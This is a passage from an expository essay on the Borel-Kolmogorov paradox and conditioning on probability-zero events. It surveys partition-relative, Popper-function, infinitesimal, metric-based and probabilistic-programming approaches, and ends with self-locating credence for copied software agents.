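*The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* (Meehan and Zhang 2020) gives an example without a sphere. Two projectiles bounce off two obstacles, and their speeds afterwards, X and Y, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre per second. Given that the speeds are equal, what is the probability that X is above 1/2?

Suppose first that the agent treats the speeds as nearly equal when they differ by at most 0.01. For any value of X, Y can then lie in a range about 0.02 wide, so near-equality doesn't favour any value of X over another. As the tolerance shrinks, the probability that X is above 1/2 stays at 1/2.

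Now suppose that the agent instead requires the ratio X/Y to be within 0.01 of 1. This leaves Y a range of about 0.018 when X is 0.9, but only 0.002 when X is 0.1. Fast pairs pass the test more easily than slow ones, in proportion to their speed. In the limit, X has density 2x, and the probability that it is above 1/2 is

∫ 2x dx, taken from 1/2 to 1, = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

As on the globe, each answer comes from a rule that varies continuously across a whole partition. If the agent observes that X − Y = d, with d between 0 and 1/2, X is uniform between d and 1, and the probability that X is above 1/2 is 0.5/(1 − d). This equals 1/2 when d is 0. If the agent observes the ratio r = X/Y, the probability is 3/4 for every r of at least 1, 1 − 1/(4r²) for r between 1/2 and 1, and zero for smaller r. The average over all ratios is again the prior of 1/2, because ratios above 1 have total probability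 1/2 and contribute 3/8, and ratios below 1 contribute the other 1/8.

Comparing kinetic energies gives another answer. If the projectiles have the same mass, their speeds are equal exactly when their kinetic energies are equal, and kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. So the agent might treat the speeds as nearly equal when X² and Y² differ by at most some small tolerance. This test is very lenient at low speeds. With a tolerance of 0.01, any two speeds below 0.1 count as nearly equal. The probability that X is above 1/2 is then about 0.20. It drops to about 0.09 with a tolerance of one millionth, and tends to zero as the tolerance shrinks. The same is true for any positive speed in place of 1/2, so in the limit the agent becomes certain that both projectiles are at rest.

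In general, if the test leaves Y a range proportional to x^k when X is x, with k above −1, the answer is 1 − 1/2^(k+1). Differences correspond to k = 0 and ratios to k = 1, and other choices of k give every other value between 0 and 1. Meehan and Zhang cite a paper on this by Arnold and Robertson, entitled *The conditional distribution of X given X=Y can be almost anything!*

Meehan and Zhang argue that closeness need not be measured by the difference. Suppose the populations of two counties grow from 10 and 20 to 100 and 110. The difference stays at 10, but there is a clear sense in which the populations have become closer. Meehan and Zhang also imagine people who measure speed on a logarithmic scale. Even if these people agree that closeness means a small difference, a small difference on their scale is a ratio near 1 on ours, so they will answer 3/4.

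Even though the projectiles are independent, a coincidence between them can be evidence about how fast either one is. The same is true of coins. Suppose two independent coins each land heads with probability 0.6. Given that they land the same way, the probability that both landed heads is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. With two fair coins it would be 1/2. A match between independent quantities favours the values that were more likely to begin with, so it is uninformative only when the quantities are uniform.

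One could therefore restrict the argument to uniformly distributed quantities, such as the two speeds. Meehan and Zhang prove that this restricted principle holds whenever a match has positive probability. But they also prove that, for two independent quantities with the same non-uniform distribution, learning of a match that has positive probability always changes the probabilities. Suppose we extend both principles to null events. The speeds match exactly when the kinetic energies do, so learning of either match should have the same effect. But the principles imply that it should change nothing, because the speeds are uniform, and also that it should change something, because the energies are not.

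### Uniqueness and Equivalence

Meehan and Zhang trace the paradox to a conflict between two claims about the probability of "fast" (X is above 1/2) given "same speed" (X equals Y). *Uniqueness* is the claim that this probability is well defined and can be worked out from the description of the set-up. *Equivalence* is the claim that the probability of fast is the same given any event that necessarily occurs exactly when same speed does.

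Both claims seem hard to deny. The description gives the full joint distribution of X and Y, which would be enough if same speed had positive probability. If two events can't occur without each other, it is odd to say that one makes fast more likely and the other doesn't. But "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" are necessarily equivalent, and nothing in the set-up favors 1/2 over 3/4.

Premise 3 of the argument that updates can be ill-defined was that the prior and the event learnt must together fix the update. This implies Uniqueness, because it allows no information beyond the prior, and Equivalence, because the update then depends only on the event and not on how someone describes it or which alternatives it has. Since these two claims conflict, premise 3 is false for some null events, and the remaining question is which part of it to give up. Meehan and Zhang discuss physical probability,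 or chance, while the argument concerns credence, and the best response may differ between the two.

### Making the partition part of the condition

Kolmogorov rejected conditioning on an isolated null event and allowed a distribution along the Greenwich circle only when the circle is treated as one cell of a partition. In a passage that Myrvold quotes, Easwaran builds this into the notation by making conditional credence a function of the hypothesis, the evidence and the partition that contains the evidence. Fast then has probability 1/2 given same speed under the partition by differences, and 3/4 under the partition by ratios. This view, partition-relativity, gives up Uniqueness for the bare event and Equivalence for events that an agent learns as cells of different partitions.

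Meehan and Zhang list Jaynes and Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei among others who relativize conditional probability in this way. The more confident defenders of this view call the puzzle a pseudo-paradox. They agree that a change of coordinates should never change a probability, but they deny that it does so on the globe. A change of coordinates relabels every point but leaves the same points together in each cell. An agent that observes the meridian circle and calculates correctly will get 1/2 in any coordinates. To get 1/3, it must group the points into different cells, and it is then answering a different question.

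This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an agent that has no partition in mind beyond the event itself. Suppose an assistant checks whether the point is on the Greenwich circle and reports only "yes" or "no". Like the lit lamp, "yes" is a null observation without neighbours, so neither the averaging condition nor continuity restricts the posterior. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Meehan and Zhang quote, find this unacceptable. They say that a statistician who learns that X = Y has to arrive at some distribution for X.

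Some mathematicians reply that the statistician's question is incomplete. Yan and colleagues hold that a density conditional on a null event is meaningless unless the event is specified through a random variable. *The lion in the attic* (2020) recommends asking for the distribution of X given W = 0, where W = X − Y, but concedes that this does not help someone who must condition on a set with no specified variable.

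According to Meehan and Zhang, Rescorla complains that the usual relativizing accounts only stipulate that credence depends on a partition and don't explain why. His own explanation is that the paradox is a Frege case. Gottlob Frege observed that someone can believe that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is, although both are Venus. What a person can rationally believe about an object depends on how they represent it. Rescorla holds that the same is true of events, so an agent can rationally have one credence conditional on "the difference is 0" and another conditional on "the ratio is 1".

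The comparison with Venus is imperfect. A person with different beliefs about the two stars usually doesn't know that they are the same, and will reconcile those beliefs on finding out. An agent that has done the algebra already knows that the difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1 (except when both speeds are zero). If the event had positive probability, an agent certain of this would have to give fast the same probability under both descriptions, since the ratio formula would use the same numbers. So ignorance of the identity can't explain why the descriptions matter at a null event. The descriptions do differ in the alternatives they suggest, which are other differences in one case and other ratios in the other. Rescorla's explanation is therefore most convincing when we can tell from the representation which partition the agent is using.

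### Primitive conditional probability

Hájek and Kadane et al. blame the formalism instead. Kolmogorov's theory derives conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic and analysing unconditional probability in terms of it. On this approach, the ratio formula constrains conditional probabilities when the condition has positive probability.

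Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each gave axioms for primitive conditional probabilities. A Popper function is a two-place function that assigns a probability to A given B even when B is null. Its central axiom is a multiplication rule:

P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

If B has positive probability given C, dividing by that probability yields the ratio formula. But if C is the whole space and B is the event same speed, B has probability zero, so the rule, like the averaging condition, allows any probability of fast given same speed.

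The rule does constrain how conditional probabilities given null events relate to one another. Suppose a Popper function gives X density 2x given same speed. Given that the speeds are equal and above 1/2, the probability that they are above 3/4 must be (7/16)/(3/4), or 7/12. If X is instead uniform given same speed, that probability must be 1/2. So an agent that has chosen a distribution along the diagonal knows how to update if it learns more about where on the diagonal the speeds lie.

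But the axioms don't determine the distribution along the diagonal. Meehan and Zhang use a theorem by Lester Dubins to point out that, for every answer the limit method can yield, some Popper function gives that answer and fits everything else in the set-up. One gives 1/2, for example, and another gives 3/4. Equivalence follows from the axioms because a Popper function takes events, not descriptions of them, as its arguments, so anyone who uses Popper functions here has to give up Uniqueness.

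An agent with a Popper function always has a definite posterior. If we count the whole function as the agent's prior, premise 3 is true of that agent, because the prior now includes an answer for every null event. But this moves the indeterminacy from the update to the prior. Two agents can agree on all unconditional probabilities and on every chance mechanism in the story, and still have Popper functions that assign different probabilities to "fast" given "same speed".

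Symmetry might select one function. On the globe, a natural requirement is that conditional probabilities stay the same when the whole arrangement is rotated. Myrvold shows that this forces a uniform distribution along every circle, which gives 1/3 for the Greenwich circle. He also constructs a conditional probability function that meets the requirement for all circles and all their subsets of positive length.

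The requirement causes problems for smaller sets. Myrvold's example is the set of points on the equator whose longitude is a rational number. Rotating the globe about its axis through any rational angle maps this set onto itself, so symmetry requires that equal stretches of the equator have equal probability given this set. Each point must then have probability zero. But the set has only countably many points, so by countable additivity their probabilities would sum to zero instead of one. Conditioning on this set therefore means giving up either the symmetry or countable additivity.

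### The cost of ignoring the partition

Even for great circles, an agent that updates by the rotationally symmetric function can lose money for certain. Before it learns anything, its credence that the point is within 30° of the equator is 1/2. A bookie sells it, for 1/2, a ticket that pays 1 if the point is in that region. The agent then learns which meridian circle the point is on. Whichever it is, symmetry requires the agent's credence to fall to 1/3, so it will sell the ticket back for 1/3 and lose 1/6. (If the point is a pole, the ticket is worthless and the agent loses 1/2.) The agent can predict that it will lose money, since it knows beforehand that its credence will drop.

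Rescorla's theorem implies this kind of Dutch book when an agent violates the averaging condition. The values on the meridian circles are all 1/3, so they cannot average to 1/2. An agent that uses the continuous rule for meridians keeps its credence at 1/2 and avoids the loss.

A less symmetric function would not satisfy the averaging condition for every choice of poles either. The agent could use the meridian rule only for circles through the North and South Poles, and so avoid losing money when it learns which of these circles contains the point. But someone else might choose another pair of opposite points as poles and tell the agent which circle through those contains the point. The averaging condition then requires a density that peaks 90° from the new poles. Every great circle contains infinitely many pairs of opposite points, and a single distribution along the circle can have the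 right peaks for at most one pair.

Kolmogorov noted that rules for any two partitions can conflict only on a set of probability zero. On the globe, the meridian circles and the circles parallel to the Greenwich circle share only the Greenwich circle. Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that across enough partitions taken together, the conflict may arise with probability one. For example, suppose a single function assigns a distribution to every great circle regardless of the partition, and these distributions vary measurably from circle to circle. Each distribution suits at most one pair of poles, so the function violates the averaging condition for almost every choice of poles.

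So an agent that may learn its position through any of these partitions has a reason to give up Equivalence for its credences, whether or not Rescorla's view of representation is right. If the agent always gives the same posterior for the same circle, its posteriors won't average back to its prior in most of the partitions through which it could learn the circle.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

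Another possible response is to give same speed an infinitesimal probability instead of zero, so that the ratio formula applies to it directly. Hájek notes that countable additivity can't be stated in the usual way for such probabilities. A more immediate problem is that the ratio of two infinitesimals depends on how we choose them.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss gives an example with only two points. A number X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that it is either 1/9 or 4/9. It seems obvious that each has probability 1/2. But suppose someone produced X by throwing a dart at a round target of radius 1, with equal areas equally likely to be hit, and squaring the dart's distance from the centre. X is still uniform, because the disc of radius r covers a fraction r² of the target. If X is 1/9, the dart hit a circle of radius 1/3, and if X is 4/9, it hit a circle of radius 2/3,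 which is twice as long. Now 1/9 seems to have probability 1/3.

Someone who assigns infinitesimals must decide whether 4/9 is as probable as 1/9 or twice as probable. The uniform distribution does not settle this, and neither does the dart by itself. Pruss adds in a comment that one could generate the dart's position by first drawing a uniform number and using its square root as the distance from the centre, which again suggests 1/2. Myrvold considers a convention that gives equal probability to the members of any finite set of null points. The convention is consistent, but it implies that if a quantity is very sharply concentrated around 1/2, the values 1/2 and 9/10 are still equally likely given that it takes one of them.

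The two speeds have the same problem. An infinitesimal probability is rather like the probability of a cell in an extremely fine grid, and a coarse grid already shows the difficulty. If we divide the range of speeds into four equal steps, then given that both speeds are in the same step, the probability that they are above 1/2 is 1/2. If we divide the range of kinetic energy into four equal steps instead, the matching ranges of speed have probabilities of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13. The probability that both speeds fall in a particular range is the square of that range's probability. The last three squares make up about 26% of the total, so given that both speeds are in the same energy step, the probability that they are above 1/2 is only about 0.26. Refining the speed grid leaves the answer at 1/2, while refining the energy grid moves it towards zero.

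In systems with infinitesimal probabilities, an ultrafilter plays a similar role by specifying how to add up infinitely many infinitesimals. Meehan and Zhang report that the probability of fast given same speed typically depends on the choice of ultrafilter. They conclude that every formalism needs an extra ingredient, such as a partition, a limiting procedure, a Popper function or an ultrafilter, and that none includes a way to justify choosing a particular one.

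### Keeping Equivalence and rejecting Uniqueness

Myrvold prefers to do without the extra ingredient. He rejects the physicist E. T. Jaynes's remark that the term "great circle" is ambiguous until we specify the limit that produces it. Many sequences of strips shrink to the Greenwich circle, but none of them produces it. "A circle is just a circle", Myrvold writes, and a probability conditional on the circle should depend only on the circle. Since the uniform distribution on the globe gives no reason to prefer either 1/3 or 1/2, he thinks it is usually best to leave the probability undefined.

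He argues that this matters less than people suppose. The rules for meridians and parallels remain useful for calculating ordinary probabilities, whether or not we read their values as conditional probabilities. Some set-ups also single out a partition. Suppose someone throws a ball onto a square table, it lands at distance x from the left edge, and they then throw a second ball. Given x, we can say without any problem that the chance of the second ball landing to the left of the first is x, because the process has a first stage with x as its outcome. If someone chose the point on the globe by first choosing a meridian circle and then a point on it, that process would support 1/2 in the same way.

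Meehan and Zhang also keep Equivalence and reject Uniqueness, but they think the probability of fast given same speed has a single true value. They deny that anyone can work it out from the description of the two projectiles. They say it most plausibly depends on physical features of the set-up that the description leaves out. They accept that credences might depend on how an agent represents an event, as Rescorla holds, but find it much harder to believe that chances do.

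They don't want to discard such conditional probabilities, because scientists rely on them. Medical imaging researchers, for example, have calculated how a gamma ray scatters in one direction given its exact scattering angle in another, by assuming that the two angles are independent. But the two speeds were also independent, and their independence did not determine the answer.

Their evidence that physical facts can fill the gap comes from a 1959 paper by Mark Kac and David Slepian. A particle moves randomly along a line, and at any moment its position and velocity are independent. How likely is it to be moving forward faster than a given speed when it is at a point a? One method considers the particle at a fixed time and requires it to be within a small distance of a. Because position and velocity are independent, this doesn't change the distribution of its velocity. Another method requires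 the particle to pass through a at some moment during a short interval. This makes high speeds more probable, because a fast particle is more likely to reach a in that time. The motion is ergodic, which roughly means that probabilities match long-run frequencies. If an observer recorded the velocity every time the particle passed a, the frequencies would approach the probabilities given by the second method, not the first.

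## How a sensor, a limit or a metric selects an answer

In the moving-particle example, how an observer collected velocities determined which conditional probability matched the frequencies. A sensor can likewise settle which conditional probability applies, because it determines what its user learns.

### Readings of finite precision

Leon Bungert and Philipp Wacker discuss an example in *The lion in the attic*. An unknown quantity X and an independent noise term Y each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A meter displays the ratio Z = Y/X. Suppose it rounds to two decimals and shows −1.00. The agent has learnt that Z lies between −1.005 and −0.995. This event has a prior probability of about 0.0016, so the ratio formula applies, and the probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 is about 0.22.

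An exact reading of −1 would give almost the same probability. The usual density calculation gives X the density |x|e^(−x²), so the probability is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 0.221. For every exact ratio in the rounding interval, the probability is between 0.220 and 0.223.

Now suppose the meter displays the sum X + Y instead and shows 0.00. Apart from the case where X and Y are both 0, the sum is 0 exactly when the ratio is −1, so if both meters were infinitely precise, their readings would correspond to the same null event. Yet the probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 is now about 0.52.

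With finite precision there is no paradox, because a reading of −1.00 for the ratio Y/X and a reading of 0.00 for the sum X + Y are different events. If X is 10 and Y is −10.04, the ratio rounds to −1.00 but the sum is −0.04. If X is 0.001 and Y is 0.003, the sum rounds to 0.00 but the ratio is 3.

Real sensors are also noisy. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, treats noise and rounding as separate sources of uncertainty. If a device displays 45.88, the agent can conclude that the true value plus some random error fell between 45.875 and 45.885. That event has positive probability too. Premise 2, that some of an agent's evidence is null, is therefore false of an agent that learns about the world only through digital displays.

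Such an agent may still calculate as if its readings were exact. Jacobs points out that a density is usually easier to compute than the probability of an interval. The shortcut works when the posterior changes little across the interval, but it can fail badly. In the earlier unit-square example, one percent of the probability is packed into a box 0.0001 wide around X = 0.3. An exact reading of 0.3 makes it 99% likely that the point came from the box. If the sensor rounds to two decimals, a reading of 0.30 makes it only about 50% likely, because the rest of the strip between 0.295 and 0.305 has nearly as much probability as the box.

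### The limit of better instruments

As a meter becomes more precise, the posterior approaches the one for an exact reading. Yan and colleagues note that it doesn't matter how fast the interval shrinks on each side. An interval from y − δ to y + 2δ has the same limit as a symmetric one, provided the densities are continuous. The display's scale therefore doesn't affect the limit, since a meter that showed the cube of the ratio would only make the intervals slightly lopsided.

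Tjur turned this idea into a definition, which Trésor and Lukashchuk summarize. One chooses a quantity t that depends on the true state, applies the ratio formula to the event that t falls in a small set B around its observed value, and then shrinks B to that value. If the posteriors converge to the same limit however B shrinks, that limit is the conditional distribution. The definition therefore requires a quantity t and a notion of closeness in addition to the prior. It does not settle whether the answer is 0.22 or 0.52, because the posteriors converge whether t is the ratio or the sum.

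If "converge" means taking the limit of each event's probability separately, the result is never a probability distribution, as Saad (2026) proves in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*. Consider the event that the sum is exactly 0. Its probability given any of the shrinking intervals is zero, so its limit is zero. But each interval has a limiting probability of one, and the event is the intersection of all the intervals, so countable additivity would require it to have probability one.

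Tjur's definition avoids the contradiction by using weak convergence, which requires only that the averages of bounded continuous functions converge. As the interval shrinks, the agent's credence concentrates around the line X + Y = 0. The line itself has credence 0 at every step but credence 1 in the weak limit. Saad cites a 1979 result by Pfanzagl that, for a fixed quantity and under standard assumptions, such limits give a regular conditional distribution for almost every reading.

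Yan and colleagues argue that ordinary Bayesian inference avoids the paradox because statisticians condition on a random variable, not on an isolated null event. This gives them a posterior for every possible value of the variable, as with the bus waits, and these posteriors must average to the prior. A density conditional on an isolated null event implies nothing about any event of positive probability, which Yan and colleagues take as a reason not to define one.

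Choosing a variable amounts to choosing Kolmogorov's partition. This removes the conflict between 0.22 and 0.52 for anyone who knows what the meter measures, but someone who has only the equation X = −Y gets no answer.

### Rules based on distance

Bungert and Wacker want an answer for that person as well. Their rule restricts the prior density f to the null set M and rescales it:

P(A given M) = ∫ f dH over the part of M in A / ∫ f dH over M.

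H is the Hausdorff measure, which generalizes length and area to curved sets. On the line X + Y = 0, the prior density at the point (x, −x) is proportional to e^(−x²), and equal steps in x cover equal lengths of the line. X therefore has density proportional to e^(−x²), which gives the answer 0.52.

They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, conditioning on a quantity agrees with this rule if the strip of nearby values has the same width all along the set. The sum meets this condition. For the ratio, the strip is a pair of wedges that meet at the origin, and its width grows in proportion to |x|, which produces the extra factor of |x| in |x|e^(−x²).

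Bungert and Wacker call their rule canonical because it needs only the prior and the ordinary distance between points. But they make an exception when someone has measured a variable. If a meter displays the ratio, the agent should use the ratio and answer 0.22. They admit that one may then "wonder how canonical" the rule is, and reply that the measurement changes which coordinates are right for describing the problem.

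Even without a measurement, the rule can depend on the units. Suppose a chart plots a temperature horizontally, in degrees from average, and a length vertically, in metres from average. The two are independent and standard normal, and the agent learns only that the point is on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The rule spreads credence evenly around the circle, so the probability that the length is within half a metre of average is 1/3. If we redraw the chart in centimetres, the circle becomes an ellipse a hundred times as tall as it is wide. Almost all of its perimeter lies on the two steep sides, so the same probability rises to about 1/2.

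Trésor and Lukashchuk make the notion of distance an explicit input, called a metric. They combine it with the maximum entropy principle, which tells an agent to satisfy a constraint while departing as little as possible from its prior. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one, where the new distribution supplies the weights for the average. This is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a null event, so the agent can't simply require all its credence to be on the line. Instead it approaches the line in stages:

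1. Use the metric to find the distance d from each possibility to the null set.
2. Require the average of d² to be at most some small number σ². (A cap on d keeps the mathematics tractable and does not affect the result.)
3. Find the distribution that meets this requirement with the smallest divergence from the prior. It is the prior density multiplied by e^(−ad²) and rescaled, where the number a depends on σ and grows without bound as σ shrinks.
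4. Let σ go to zero. If the distributions converge weakly, the limit is the posterior.

This procedure gives 0.52 with ordinary distance on a chart of X and Y, and 0.22 with ordinary distance on a chart of X and the ratio Z. On the globe, it gives 1/3 with distance along the surface and 1/2 with distance on a flat chart of latitude and longitude. Trésor and Lukashchuk prove that the posterior is unique once the agent has chosen a metric. They also recover the ratio formula for events of positive probability and the textbook formula for densities in standard models.

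The entropy principle itself has little effect on which answer is selected. In the cases covered by their existence theorem, the posterior probability of any part of the null set is its share of the probability in a thin shell around the set. Applying the ratio formula to the shell and letting it shrink, as Mosegaard and Tarantola had already proposed in 2002, gives the same answer. The new method's advantage is computational. At each stage the agent needs only the distance from a point to the null set, so it can use standard sampling software without finding coordinates for the set.

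### Testing a metric

Trésor and Lukashchuk tested the choice of metric in a simulation of orientation tracking. An object's orientation consists of its yaw (the compass direction it points in), its pitch (how far it points above or below the horizontal) and its roll. In each trial, the simulation drew an orientation uniformly, and a noisy sensor reported it. A second instrument accepted the trial only if the yaw was within 0.29° of a target. An analyst then took the yaw to be exactly on target, which is a null event, and calculated a 90% interval for the pitch. Trésor and Lukashchuk ran 2,000 trials at each of seven noise levels, from 3° to 150°.

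The second instrument came in two versions. One worked like a camera and measured the tolerance as an angle in space, while the other worked like an encoder on a vertical axle and measured it as a difference in yaw. The two measures differ most when the object points almost straight up or down, because a large change of yaw then hardly moves its axis. The camera version accepted many yaws at these steep pitches, so they were more common among its accepted trials. The encoder version accepted the same share of trials at every pitch.

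Two analysts, one with each metric, processed the data from both versions. In each version, only the analyst whose metric matched the instrument was calibrated, meaning that their 90% intervals contained the true pitch about 90% of the time. The analysts nearly agreed at low noise and diverged as the noise increased. Changing the tolerance to 0.1° or 1° made no noticeable difference.

In the extreme case of a useless sensor, the analyst with the encoder's metric would report an interval from −64° to 64°, which would contain the true pitch in only 71% of the camera's trials. The other analyst would report −81° to 81°, which would contain it in 99% of the encoder's trials.

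The ratio formula predicts this result, because passing the second instrument's test has positive probability. Any other rule with the same neighbourhoods would have performed equally well, so the experiment doesn't support maximum entropy in particular. But it does count against looking for one natural metric. Only one metric on orientations, up to scale, stays the same under all rotations, and the analyst who used it was miscalibrated with the encoder.

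Trésor and Lukashchuk also tried real data, for which nobody knows the right metric. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. If a rock later acquires a second magnetization, geologists can often establish only that the original direction lies on a certain great circle of the sphere of directions. Eleven sites in an existing dataset had both rocks of this kind and enough rocks with a clear direction. For each site, the researchers fitted a prior to some of the clear directions, conditioned it on a great circle, and checked how well the posterior predicted a direction they had held back.

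They compared a flat metric, which ignores the curvature of the sphere, with two curved ones: ordinary distance on the sphere and a metric fitted to the scatter at the site. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability density the posterior assigned to the held-back direction, so lower is better. On average, the curved metrics scored 0.023 lower than the flat one, which corresponds to a density about 2% higher. The curved metrics did better at 7 of the 11 sites, and the difference in score (curved minus flat) ranged from −0.246 to +0.009.

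By these figures, one site produced almost the whole gain. An average of −0.023 over 11 sites totals about −0.25, and the best site alone contributed −0.246. The fitted metric clearly beat ordinary distance on the sphere at the two sites with widely scattered directions, by 0.238 on average, but was very slightly worse on average at the other nine. Trésor and Lukashchuk consider the dataset too small for a general conclusion. The study shows that data can bear on the choice of metric, but it offers little evidence about which metric geologists should use.

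### Programs that condition on exact values

The same choice can be hidden in software. In a probabilistic programming language, a user describes a model with random draws and "observe" statements, and the system computes the conditional distribution. A common method is to run the program many times and weight each run by how probable it makes the observations. If the observed quantity is continuous, the weight is a density. Jacobs shows that the result can then depend on the units.

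One of Jacobs's programs draws a person's height from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5 metres. It then tosses a fair coin and, only on heads, observes that a measurement with a standard error of 0.1 metres came out at exactly 2.0 metres. In five test runs, the average height was about 1.81 metres. When he rewrote the program in centimetres, the average was about 170 centimetres.

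The system's error is to compare a density with a probability. The density of a measurement of 2.0 metres is about 0.66 per metre, or 0.0066 per centimetre, and the system compares this number with the weight of a tails run, which is 1 in any units. It does not need to condition on a null event, because the event "tails, or heads and a measurement of exactly 2.0" has probability 1/2. The ratio formula therefore applies, and it gives heads probability zero and an average height of 1.7 metres.

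Another of Jacobs's programs does condition on a null event. On heads it observes a height of 2.0 metres, and on tails a weight of 90 kilograms, again with measurement error, so it compares a density per metre with a density per kilogram. With his numbers, the probability of heads is about 98% if height is in metres and 38% if it is in centimetres.

A third program has no branches. Two sound levels on a logarithmic scale have normal distributions with means 10 and 15 and standard deviation 5, and the program observes that they are equal. The first level then has a mean of 12.5. If the program instead observes that the two energies are equal, the mean level drops to 0, which is the same problem as with the two speeds.

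Jacobs repairs this by requiring an interval in every "observe" statement. For an exact observation, the interval's width is an infinitesimal ε times a constant in the same units as the observation. The system then calculates with numbers of the form rεⁿ. It multiplies them in the usual way, but when it adds two with different powers of ε, it keeps only the one with the lower power, since the other is negligible. In the first program, heads runs have weights proportional to ε and tails runs have weight 1, so only tails runs count and the average is 1.7 metres, whatever units the program uses. Jacobs proves that when such a calculation succeeds, it gives the limit of the results for ordinary intervals as their widths shrink to zero together.

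Programmers must now choose the constants. When the program observes either a height or a weight, the probability of heads depends on the ratio of the two widths. Saad objects that these constants are arbitrary and come from outside the model. He traces the problem to the evidence, because "a height of 2 or a weight of 90" overlaps with "a height of 1 or a weight of 90" but is not the same event, so the two can't be cells of one partition. He proposes that a program should first declare a single quantity to observe and then state its observed value. If that quantity included which instrument the program had used, the observation would reveal how the coin landed.

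*Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) takes a similar precaution by limiting null observations to direct comparisons and treating each as the numerical outcome of an experiment, such as a tape measure reading.

Saad's proposal gives programs a clear meaning, but the widths are not always arbitrary, because they can describe the precision of real instruments. Suppose a colleague tosses the coin, makes the measurement, and says only that the result was "2.00 metres or 90 kilograms, whichever I measured". If the tape measure reads to the nearest centimetre and the scales to the nearest kilogram, the probability of heads is about 38%. If the scales read to the nearest 100 grams, it is about 86%, because a more precise instrument is less likely to show any particular reading.

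### Whether the choice has only moved

The obvious objection to all these rules is that an agent that did not know which posterior to adopt now doesn't know which quantity, metric or interval width to adopt. Trésor and Lukashchuk accept this, saying that their method reduces the choice of a posterior to the choice of a metric and "does not eliminate that choice".

Turning the choice into a question about the instrument still helps, because an agent can have evidence about instruments. Even an agent that is unsure how its instrument works can have a definite posterior. Suppose a light comes on when a detector finds that X and Y cancel out. The agent thinks it equally likely that the detector checks whether the sum is within 0.005 of 0 or whether the ratio is within 0.005 of −1. The light would come on with probability 0.0028 if the detector checks the sum and 0.0016 if it checks the ratio,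 so after seeing the light, the agent should give the sum detector a probability of 0.64. Given the light, the probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.52 with the sum detector and 0.22 with the ratio detector. The agent's credence that X is in that range should therefore be 0.64 × 0.52 + 0.36 × 0.22, or about 0.41. This calculation needs only the ratio formula and a prior that covers the detector as well as X and Y.

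The objection is much stronger when there is no instrument. If the agent only asks what it would believe about X on the supposition that X = −Y exactly, it can choose a metric and calculate an answer, but it has no detector for the metric to match. It also couldn't test the answer by experiment. However many independent pairs of X and Y it drew, with probability one none would satisfy X = −Y exactly, so it would have no frequencies to compare with 0.22 and 0.52.

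## Being told which of finitely many copies one is

Copies of a software agent can also learn from a digital display. In the laboratory with ten copies, each screen can show only ten different messages. If a copy gives being copy 7 any positive credence, such as 1/10 or 0.03, before the screens light up, the ratio formula applies to the message "You are copy 7".

The choices of version and partition make no difference here. Any two versions are equal on a cell with positive probability. The partition has ten cells if a copy reads its number from the screen, and two if it only asks "Am I copy 7?" But the ratio formula uses only the event learned, so a copy that learns it is copy 7 has the same credences either way.

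The message has probability zero only for a copy that gave zero credence to being copy 7, perhaps because it was certain that it was copy 1. If its screen then showed a 7, its prior would not determine its new credences, just as the agent's prior did not when the lamp lit up.

### Countably many observations

The same reasoning works whenever the possible observations can be put in a list, even an infinite one. Two versions of the conditional probability can differ only on observations with probability zero, and by countable additivity these have a total probability of zero. So with probability one, the agent will observe something to which the ratio formula applies.

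An agent with finite digital input is always in this position. A camera with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel can produce 2^24,000,000 images, a finite number. Even if there is no limit on how long the agent runs, its possible input histories are finite strings of bits, and we can list them in order of length.

Some priors give every finite string a positive probability. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, the prior probability of a string is the chance that a universal computer running a program of random bits will print something beginning with that string. Every finite string is printed by some program, and if that program is L bits long, the random bits will spell it out with probability 1/2^L, so the string has at least that probability. (Some random programs stall, so the probabilities need rescaling to sum to 1.) An infinite sequence of inputs can still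 have probability zero, but at any time the agent has seen only a finite part of it.

### One copy or a hundred

The ratio formula needs a prior over centred worlds, which the description of an experiment may not supply. Suppose the laboratory tosses a fair coin and makes one copy if it lands heads and 100 numbered copies if it lands tails. Every copy knows this, and all the rooms look alike. A copy then reads "You are copy 1" on a screen. How confident should it be that there are 100 copies?

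Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, set out two rules that give different answers.

*Self-sampling* gives each world its ordinary probability and divides this equally among everyone in it. The only copy in the heads world gets 1/2, and each copy in the tails world gets 1/200. The message rules out everyone except copy 1 in each world, so the credence that there are 100 copies is (1/200) / (1/2 + 1/200), or 1/101.

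*Self-indication* gives every copy the full probability of its world and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Copy 1 in the heads world and copy 1 in the tails world therefore have equal weight, so an agent who learns that it is copy 1 has credence 1/2 that there are 100 copies.

The rules also disagree before the message arrives:

| Rule | Credence in 100 copies before the message | After "You are copy 1" |
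|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Self-indication | 100/101 | 1/2 |

No event here has probability zero. The message has probability 101/200 under self-sampling and 2/101 under self-indication, so the ratio formula gives the posterior in both cases.

Self-indication makes 100 copies very likely before anyone has learnt anything, which may seem odd. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a 2026 draft by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, explains this with an ur-prior, a fixed starting point that an agent conditions on all its present evidence. Following Isaacs and colleagues, the draft lets the ur-prior include the possibility that one never exists. In the heads world, copy 1 gets 1/100 of the world's probability, and not existing gets the other 99/100. In the tails world, each of the 100 copies gets 1/100. An agent that conditions on "I exist" then has a credence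 of 100/101 in the tails world. The two rules are therefore two different ur-priors, and an agent can condition on either in the usual way.

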